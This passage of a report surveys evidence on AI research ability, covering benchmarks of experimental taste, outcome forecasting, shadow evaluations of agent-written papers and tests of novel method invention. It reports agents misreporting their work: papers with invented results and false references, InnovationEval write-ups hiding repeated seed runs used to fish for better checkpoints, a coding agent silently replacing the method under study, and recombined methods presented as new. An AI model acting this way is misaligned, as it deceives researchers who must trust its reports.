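Models reach these scores by working differently from the experts. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much identical runs differed, then discarded any one-off gain smaller than that difference. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing per experiment. The best human attempts averaged 49 proposed experiments and 5 cancellations, while Opus 5.5 averaged 24 and fewer than 2. Fable 5.1 rarely cancelled experiments, and when it did, the reason was usually a bug in the code and almost never that an idea was going badly.

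Models with these weaknesses may have beaten the experts partly because TasteVal uses tasks chosen for their low-noise scoring, so mistaking luck for progress does less harm than it would elsewhere. In frontier research, a team may be unable to repeat its largest experiments, and the same mistake could lead it to use a lot of compute pursuing a gain that never existed.

Models have become better at making continued progress on a project. Older ones such as o1 often found one working method and spent the rest of the run adjusting its settings. After 30 hours of computing, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved the final result, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

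More thinking between experiments also seems to help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. With this change, the model read more widely, often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, and listed conditions under which it would stop a run. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary Opus 5.0 and cost 53% more, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain in efficiency.

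Running more experiments did not help. To check whether using a separate Coder was holding models back, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 write its own code. It made about three times as many training runs but ended with a multiplier of 0.80, almost the same as its 0.84 with a separate Coder. It was also slightly more likely to act on random variation in the validation score.

### Predicting results without running the experiment

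A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether a model could make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from earlier TasteVal runs. They gave the model the task, a description of an experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the experiments before it in the same run, then asked what validation score the new one would get. They divided the error by the typical change from one score to the next, so an error of 0.5 means the prediction was off by half the typical change.

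A forecast that repeats the last score has an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would be off by at least 0.21, judging by 24 experiments that were each run nine times with new seeds. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. A single smooth curve fits their progress fairly well, and if that trend continued, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. The models' forecasts are improving steadily, without the jump that appeared in the compute multiplier.

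Special training might speed this up. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, such as which of two methods for getting round a model's safety training would succeed more often. The ideas and results came from conference papers, and at least one idea in each test pair was newer than the model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 51% of the time unaided. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and with summaries of related papers to consult, it was right 77% of the time on 1,585 new pairs.

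A model could do well on such a test just by always picking the newer method, since published papers usually report that the new method beat the old one. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas didn't lead the system to pick them either. It did slightly favor longer and more complicated ideas.

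They also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five specialists judging each pair. The specialists' majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time and the system was right 64.4% of the time, a difference of seven pairs. The sample is small, but these experienced researchers did no better than chance in their own field. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which no model could have read about, the system got 21 right. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve. Carrying out each idea in these projects had taken a researcher 103 hours on average, so a good forecast could save a lot of work.

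The best result came from training on outcomes alone. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy stayed near chance. This part of research taste may depend more on recognizing patterns than on reasoning. If so, a model needs a long record of what worked and what failed. The leading labs presumably have better records than the conference literature, because their logs include unpublished failures.

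A test's value depends on what it counts as the right answer, and *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) uses a weak standard, the speed at which papers gather citations. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by that speed and asked models to reproduce the ranking from the papers' core ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. But citations also depend on who wrote a paper and how fashionable its subject was, and *TastyBench* itself acknowledges that citation speed is a flawed measure. No people took the test, so the results don't show that the models are worse at it than human researchers. The benchmark is also closer to a test of choosing problems than of what it calls tactical taste, which means designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. The same is true of *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton,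 2026), which found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which safety proposal was better 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people.

### Is this taste, or only optimisation?

TasteVal uses measured results in place of opinions or citations, but this exposes it to a different objection, that the models have only become better at optimising a given number, which is a much narrower skill than taste. The Researcher receives a reliable score after every submission and has to raise it. A good scientist also asks whether the score measures the right thing, and sometimes runs an experiment that will make the score worse to find out why a method works.

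Jaffe and Sherburn write that progress on their tasks has come mainly from tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods, and none of the submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. But random trial and error can't explain the scores. Opus 5.5 proposes about 24 experiments in a run, far too few for a random search to work, and the older models that mostly adjusted settings did badly. Deciding what to try next from a couple of dozen results is part of experimental taste, even if the goal is only to improve a score.

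Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how much the models depend on seeing a score. For four of the tasks, they made a version with no validation set, no scores along the way and no scoring formula, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts attempted only the ordinary version, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who also worked without a score.

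In almost every one of these runs, the models created their own test. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and assembled a test from similar public datasets. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. According to the objection, TasteVal leaves out skills such as choosing what to measure, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, was better at this. However, both models lost a similar share of their efficiency, so there is no sign yet that newer models depend less on a score provided by someone else.

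A more serious limit is how much the benchmark's tasks differ from frontier research. All the experiments run on one chip, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes. A frontier team works with thousands of chips and several colleagues, and its results may take weeks. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks as about twice as messy as the ones METR uses to measure the length of tasks AI can complete, but they note that the kinds of mess they left out are among the most important in frontier work. They also list reasons why the benchmark might understate AI's ability. They made little effort to find the best setup for each model, they spent about a thirtieth as much on an Opus 5.5 run as on an expert's, and labs may not yet be training their models for experimental taste.

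### Choosing the next step in real projects

Anthropic has tested models on situations from its own research, where there was often no score to optimize. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the human's next step or the model's was better.

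Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, and a sensible alternative to a known mistake will often look good in hindsight, so neither figure shows that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between the models is more informative because both faced the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known result of the human's choice with a guess about the model's.

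Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it was not simply favouring suggestions because they came from models. A model that wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher is about to make a mistake, and 20% when the researcher is about to do well, would win more than half overall only if researchers were making mistakes at more than roughly two thirds of such moments. Anthropic's researchers are unlikely to go wrong that often. As of April, then, a model was probably more useful for a second opinion when a project had stalled than for choosing every step.

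## Can AI pick worthwhile problems and recognise dead ends?

In TasteVal and in Anthropic's research sessions, people had already chosen the problem. Problem selection means deciding which problem deserves the next few months of work and, later, whether to give it up. This skill is harder to test than experimental taste, and probably harder to train.

### Why problem selection is hard to train

Take the team with the web-text filter again. Two small training runs can show fairly quickly whether the filter helps. It is much harder to tell whether the team should have spent the quarter on training text at all. The team may not find out until the next model ships, and even then it will know only what its own choice produced, not what it would have achieved by spending the quarter on something else.

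Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a score for each. In TasteVal, a model runs about two dozen experiments in 40 hours on one chip. A research group that finishes two projects provides only two outcomes a year, and neither has an agreed score. A lab could instead train a model on reviewers' marks or citations, but the model might learn what reviewers like without learning to choose worthwhile problems.

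Written examples are scarce too, especially of failure. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a proposal to replace papers with research files that agents can run, points out that publication turns a branching process into a linear story and drops most of what the researchers discovered along the way. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, cite two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model was often overconfident in existing methods, which did not surprise them because mathematicians rarely write down why the more obvious strategy fails.

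*The Last Human-Written Paper* reports that agents made faster progress on five open-ended machine-learning tasks when they could read about earlier failed attempts. But the same records could also stop a capable agent from trying anything that the earlier runs had not tried.

### Two unpublished papers

The most detailed test of these skills comes from a team led from Princeton University. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

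They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper asked whether a language model's stable patterns of behaviour can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The TabPFN paper sought an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make such a model less accurate, but stay silent when the data have changed harmlessly.

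The authors wrote these questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents therefore started with a topic but had to decide which version of the question to pursue, what would count as a good answer, and when an approach was hopeless.

Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that gives a model tools and keeps it working. It had $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits, full internet access and six days. Kirgis and colleagues added the sixth day because both agents had finished with drafts that their own AI reviewer rated a "weak reject". That reviewer was a helper agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

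The human authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews impressed the authors, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

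On TasteVal, the same model had matched the best human scores. One obvious difference between the two tests, though not the only one, is that TasteVal gave the model a problem small enough to score and a number to improve.

### Five ways the projects failed

The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and sorted the failures into five kinds. The first is poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents tested good ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, then presented the failures as findings. In the TabPFN project, the agent tested six signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example".

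The agents also had few creative answers to criticism. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment or found a stronger test of the same idea. David Africa, an author of the Personas paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, its replacement was narrower and duller.

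The TabPFN agent tried and dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It could have given the original question to a new helper agent that knew nothing of the failures. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and spent the rest of its time defending and revising it. It had some reason to do this, because the rules required it to submit a paper.

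These agents gave up on individual ideas too early, after weak tests, but kept working on the resulting project long after their own reviews of it had become negative. Telling an agent to be more persistent, or less, would therefore fix only one of these mistakes.

The agents also used their resources badly. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, got some encouraging results from the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. Neither agent spent half of its model credits. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing are poor at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour.

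The last failure is instruction drift, or losing track of instructions over a long project. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

Some of these failures are stronger evidence about taste than others. A few lines of code could enforce a page limit, but it is much less clear what would have stopped the TabPFN agent from believing its own negative result. The coauthors disagree about the cause, and some blame faulty reasoning or fixation on a first idea rather than a lack of creativity.

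### Was it the model or the set-up?

To check whether OpenClaw was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own agent program. The result was similar, with experiments too small to support a conclusion, no new contribution and another negative finding. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying out hypotheses, and the agent began larger tests of one candidate only when most of the money was gone. It improved on the first agent in one respect, by finding and using real data that had shifted over time or between settings. The first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

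The repeat makes a fault in OpenClaw a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The bug forced OpenClaw to restart the agent's session fourteen times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its memory of the project each time, but the two papers were about equally poor. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, mentions outside criticism that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter one would solve some of the problems. A stricter system could plausibly solve the problems with page limits and unspent money. But when the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the set-up after some pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, which was one of the mistakes it was supposed to prevent.

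Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same question in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The AI reviewers' repeated rejections are only weak evidence against bias, because both papers were bad and nobody knows whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

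A larger study from October included newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas for following up their own papers (*Into the Unknown*). The ideas were in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and the scientists set the conditions that a good paper on each one would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 ideas, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition.

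That zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because one missing file was enough to fail a paper, and 128 papers lacked a required file or record. The newer models came closer to passing than Opus 4.8 did. If a paper had to meet only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra would pass on four of its 15 papers and Opus 5.5 on three, while Opus 4.8 would still pass on none. GPT-6 Astra also marked the papers, which makes its lead over the others somewhat suspect.

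Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found that in 34 of them the agent noticed it was not meeting a requirement and carried on anyway. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol started writing the paper after recording that its new method had missed its target and done worse than the old one on all three materials used to test whether it generalised. Agents therefore also give up on goals too easily outside the two shadow evaluations. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers "no", based on early evidence from a benchmark called InnovationEval.

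### What a conference acceptance proves

Developers of automated research systems have usually preferred to test them by submitting their papers to a conference. The best-known example is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. The system is given only a broad theme and comes up with its own research questions, so this test comes closer to measuring problem selection than the shadow evaluations do.

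For *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough that the organisers would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand. It was the first paper written entirely by AI to pass peer review at such a workshop.

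The other two papers fell short of acceptance, although the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. People also did much of the problem selection, by picking out the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues rightly argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers along with many others, at a higher total cost.

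Even if a paper that an AI produced without human help were accepted, that would be weak evidence, because reviewers' decisions are partly luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of getting in, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

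In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 117 papers for about $9 each. Their system, ResearchArena, gave three commercial agents a broad topic in computer science and let them choose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. An automated reviewer from Stanford then scored the papers from the text alone. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave a typical human submission to ICLR 2025.

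The researchers then had the three agents review all the papers again, this time with access to the code and logs. Finally, two people checked each paper against its files.

| Agent | Score from text alone | Score with code and logs | Paper contradicts its code or results | False references | Experiments too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
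| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The change of reviewer may explain some of the fall in scores, since no human-written papers went through the second kind of review for comparison. The human check is better evidence. People found that some papers contained invented results or reported comparisons nobody had run, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 would get into a top conference. Much faster chips did not help Codex, whose average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

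Other work also finds that a paper's text leaves out much of what is needed to judge the research. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite an audit of automated research in which a checker detected methodological problems with 53.7% accuracy from the paper alone and 81.5% when it could also see the working files. They warn of a vicious circle in which low-effort papers overload reviewers, who then check less carefully, which makes such papers even more rewarding to produce. *FARS* (2026) describes another automated research system and reports that human experts rated the system's papers markedly lower than an automated reviewer did.

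Lenient reviews also make it harder for an agent to recognise a dead end. In ResearchArena, the AI reviewers gave credit for honest negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength. In the shadow evaluations, the same Stanford reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the other reviewers were far less positive. Both agents gave the Stanford reviewer's verdict too much weight.

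AI systems that get papers accepted may succeed partly because people stop the bad projects. Trehan and Chopra ran four AI-generated ideas through a system of agents built on 2025 models. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper accepted by Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The system had an agent for deciding what to do after a failure, but it rarely ran because people ended most of the failed experiments. In one project where training was too slow, the coding agent appeared to make progress but had in effect dropped the research question by replacing the planning method under study with a simpler, more familiar one.

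### Better studies, but not better questions

Most of these papers had such weak experiments that it is hard to tell whether their questions were any good. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested the two separately in political science. They named their benchmark SnyderBench after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and one of Hall's former advisers. They showed 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics.

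Graders, some of them AI models and others PhD candidates in the field, compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the new models from January 2026 onwards did better than Snyder on design. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although such states usually differ in other ways too. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected. Their questions did not improve as much, and graders still found them substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

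This is the clearest evidence that one of the two skills can exist without the other, but the standard was very high. Snyder's papers are highly cited, so the models were compared against questions that had already proved worthwhile over a long career, and an ordinary political scientist might also do worse in that comparison.

More fundamentally, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a meaningful idea in their field at all, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The second explanation doesn't fit well, because the graders didn't know who had asked each question. But if experts can't agree on what a good question is, a lab can't use their judgements to train a model to ask one. AI research may be in a better position, because the experienced safety researchers behind the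 TASTE benchmark mostly agreed about which proposals were better, and researchers can eventually see whether a new training method improves models.

### Is taste just another skill?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the shadow evaluations' designers, think judgement about open-ended problems is a real barrier. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they accept that agents will speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making models cheaper to run, but they do not expect this to lead to AI that improves itself in all areas. If several tasks prove hard to automate, they expect the overall speed-up to be small because of Amdahl's law.

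Anthropic raises a version of the same objection in its account of AI building itself, conceding that without judgement about which problems matter, Claude is a capable assistant that could not drive progress alone. For one of the company's best results, in April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. Its agents worked on an AI safety problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

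Anthropic replies that research taste might be "just another AI capability", one that models fail at for a time and then become good at. It points out that models have already learned to explain jokes, solve linguistic riddles and reason about what other people believe. It also argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good taste, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions and each person would steer far more work.

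The comparison with jokes is only partly convincing. Books and websites contain many explanations of jokes, and a reader can judge one in seconds. Neither is true of choosing a research direction. Anthropic's main evidence that judgement is improving is its test of next steps, which covers only decisions within a single working session. The company says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the ability to choose problems.

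The evidence on the other side comes from models that developers have since replaced. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly, with more papers and newer models, which would show whether the failures last. If grades rose from one model to the next, with the same tools and budgets, that would support Anthropic's view. If agents kept getting 1s and 2s while their TasteVal scores climbed, problem selection would look like a separate skill that current training doesn't improve. Mixing in unpublished papers by people, without telling the graders who or what wrote each paper, would deal with the worry about bias.

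The agents would still be working on a question someone else chose. To test how well they choose their own, a lab could collect project proposals from its researchers and its agents, fund a random selection, and have the same agents carry out every funded project. Any consistent difference in results between the two groups would then come from the proposals. This would take months and use a lot of compute, but a lab that wants to automate its research will need to know the answer.

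Recognising dead ends needs a different test. It would have to include both failed projects and projects that looked hopeless for weeks and then worked, because an agent that always recommended quitting would get a perfect score on failed projects alone. Labs could draw the projects from their own records, show the agent only the early part of each one, and ask whether to continue.

Both sides could also be wrong about how much this skill matters. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that open-ended research may not be on the critical path to self-improving AI. Poor problem selection would not be much of a bottleneck if models kept improving quickly in all areas while agents worked only on tasks with a clear score and people spent no more effort than before on choosing directions.

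## Can AI come up with new machine-learning ideas?

A lab that has chosen a good problem still needs a method for solving it. Often a known method works, perhaps with different settings. But if further progress depends on methods nobody has tried, and AI agents can only adapt known ones, people will have to keep supplying new ideas.

### Four degrees of novelty

Almost every new method builds on older ones, so it helps to ask how much of a method is new. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the solutions submitted in TasteVal, their benchmark of experimental taste, into four classes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes the examples below, which come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. The examples fit TasteVal's classes only roughly.

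| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | A known recipe, perhaps with different settings | Lowering a cap on the model's raw output scores from 30 to 15 |
| Composed | A new combination of known components, each used much as published | Adding ReLU² and QK-norm, two known changes to a network's layers (32% faster) |
| Modified | At least one borrowed component with a change to its structure | Adapting shortcuts between layers from a 2015 design for computer vision (8% faster) |
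| Invented | At least one component that is not in the literature | Muon, a new algorithm for updating the model's numbers during training (21% faster) |

Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 official submissions from AI models, 30 for each of 18 models, and found no inventions. They also found none in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including failed ones. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, with 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified.

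The models' submissions became more ambitious as their results improved. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better runs were composed, like the experts'. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified submission in 30.

In TasteVal, a researcher with 40 hours on one chip and a score to raise will usually do better by combining components that already work than by trying to invent a new one. The result therefore doesn't show what models would do on a problem that known components couldn't solve. It shows even less about people, because there were only about two dozen human attempts. Even if experts invented something in 10% of their attempts, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no inventions in a sample that small.

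The labels also depend on the judgement of Claude Fable 5.0, which searched the literature for each submission's components. It never used the "invented" label, so nobody knows how original a component would have to be to receive it. Jaffe and Sherburn could find out by asking the model to classify Muon using only papers from before October 2024, when Muon appeared.

### Shallow and deep improvements

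Cunningham and Shetty make a related distinction between shallow improvements, which are easy to find, and deep ones, which are hard to find. Shallow improvements include changing a constant or replacing slow code with a faster library function. Deep ones need theoretical insight, an idea from a distant field or a new design. Cunningham and Shetty compare agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Adding more robots of the same height would clear those branches sooner but wouldn't get any of the higher apples.

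In their model, both people and agents find the shallow improvements, but only people find the deep ones:

share of improvements left = λ·e^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)·e^(−h)

Here λ (lambda) is the share of improvements within the agents' reach, h is the amount of human searching and a is the amount of agent searching. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and, for the same money, search four times as fast as people. If one unit of spending buys h = 1 or a = 4, the shares left are:

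| Spending | People alone | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 48% |
| 1 | 37% | 41% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% |

The agents lead at first and then get stuck at 40%. A better AI model would raise λ and allow another burst of progress, so each generation would bring a one-time jump instead of a lasting increase in pace. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model leaves out how agents can help people with their own searches. It also ignores the shallow improvements that a deep one makes possible, such as finding the best settings for a new algorithm.

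Their evidence, from early 2026, mostly shows agents finding shallow improvements. In March, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had an agent try to improve the training of a small language model. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. Those 20 included new values for constants and even a different random seed. Karpathy considered the gains real but didn't consider the work ground-breaking research.

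The NanoGPT speedrun lets us compare people and AI on the same problem. Over 77 records, participants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Four recent records had help from AI. One of these replaced slow loops in the code and saved about 1.2%, and another merged two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%. It would be unfair to AI to compare these savings with the 21% from the Muon optimizer, which came early, when there was much more time left to save. The kind of change is better evidence than the percentage saved. In January 2026, long after the easy gains were gone, people were still finding deep improvements, including a new form of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another.

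### InnovationEval and self-distillation

In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether AI agents can develop a training method as good as one people recently invented. Owen explains that the agents must do the whole job, from having the idea to testing it and deciding when to stop. They have not seen the human method, so they can't repeat it.

They had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may get only a low score, which is the same whether one line was wrong or all of them were. SDPO also uses information about the failure, such as an error message. The model rereads its answer with that information added to its input and calculates how likely it would now be to write each piece. Training then moves the probabilities it gives without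 the error message towards these revised ones. The model in effect acts as its own teacher and learns which parts of the answer to change.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times as much as a TasteVal run, but no internet access. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower, and part of that gain came from luck across repeated, almost identical runs. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded the gains from luck, the figure fell to 15%. If the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would have scored 51.5. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

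Both agents' write-ups were misleading. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol left its own repeated runs out of its write-up. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work they had drawn on. An agent like this can take up more of a lab's time than it saves, because somebody has to check whether each discovery it announces is real.

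By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. That should have made the task much easier, but the models still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge as existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the original score, even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

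These agents already had the idea, or most of it, so a lack of ideas can't explain the whole failure. A method like SDPO depends on many details that are easy to get wrong, and a bug can make a good method look useless. Fable 5.1 had to decide whether its bad results came from the method or from its implementation, and apparently drew the wrong conclusion. The original inventors had to make the same judgment without knowing that the method would work.

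InnovationEval has so far covered only one method, and its main results come from two models that their developers have since replaced. Owen notes that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test also lacks a human comparison. Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked, and many capable researchers would presumably fail to invent something as good with the same code and 3,000 GPU-hours. These agents could not reproduce one human success, but doing so is a higher standard than matching an average researcher. Repeating the test is difficult because each generation of models must be tested on a method published too recently to be in its training data.

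### MLS-Bench

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same ability more widely, with 140 problems in 12 areas, from training language models to robotics. In each problem, the agent must improve one component, such as the training objective, and nothing else. Lyu and colleagues locked the scoring code and limited the model's size, since a bigger model can score higher without a better idea. The new method must also work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

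The agents could read the code of at least three human methods for each problem, including the best one that the team could reproduce. Each agent could test its work three times. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. No single human method is best on every measure, so the best human methods average 42.6.

| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
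| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human methods | | 42.6 |

An agent that resubmitted the best human code for every problem would have scored about 42.6, so the agents' attempts at something new lowered their scores on average. However, Opus 4.6 beat the human methods in robotics, by 45.6 to 41.7, and in optimisation and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3. The agents were also allowed only three tests, while the people who developed the competing methods had no such limit.

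Experts who examined the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the result as new. Few components were truly new, and the agents usually didn't explain why those would help. When Lyu and colleagues asked for engineering improvements instead of inventions, the weaker models' scores rose, but those of the two strongest, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hardly changed. These two were apparently no better at tuning existing methods than at looking for new ones.

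Giving the agents more knowledge didn't help much either. With web search or detailed derivations from the papers behind the human methods, they improved no more than they would have by revising their work again. This fits the InnovationEval result, where Fable 5 did not match SDPO even when it had the SDPO paper.

Lyu and colleagues gave agents more control over their experiments on five problems about pretraining language models. Instead of running two full-size tests, an agent could use the same compute for up to 20 tests on models ranging from about a seventh of full size to full size. A good researcher would use the small tests to rule out weak ideas using less compute. Only GPT-5.4 benefited, and it used little of the compute budget, while Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse. The agents therefore had trouble identifying which of their ideas were good, as well as coming up with good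 ideas.

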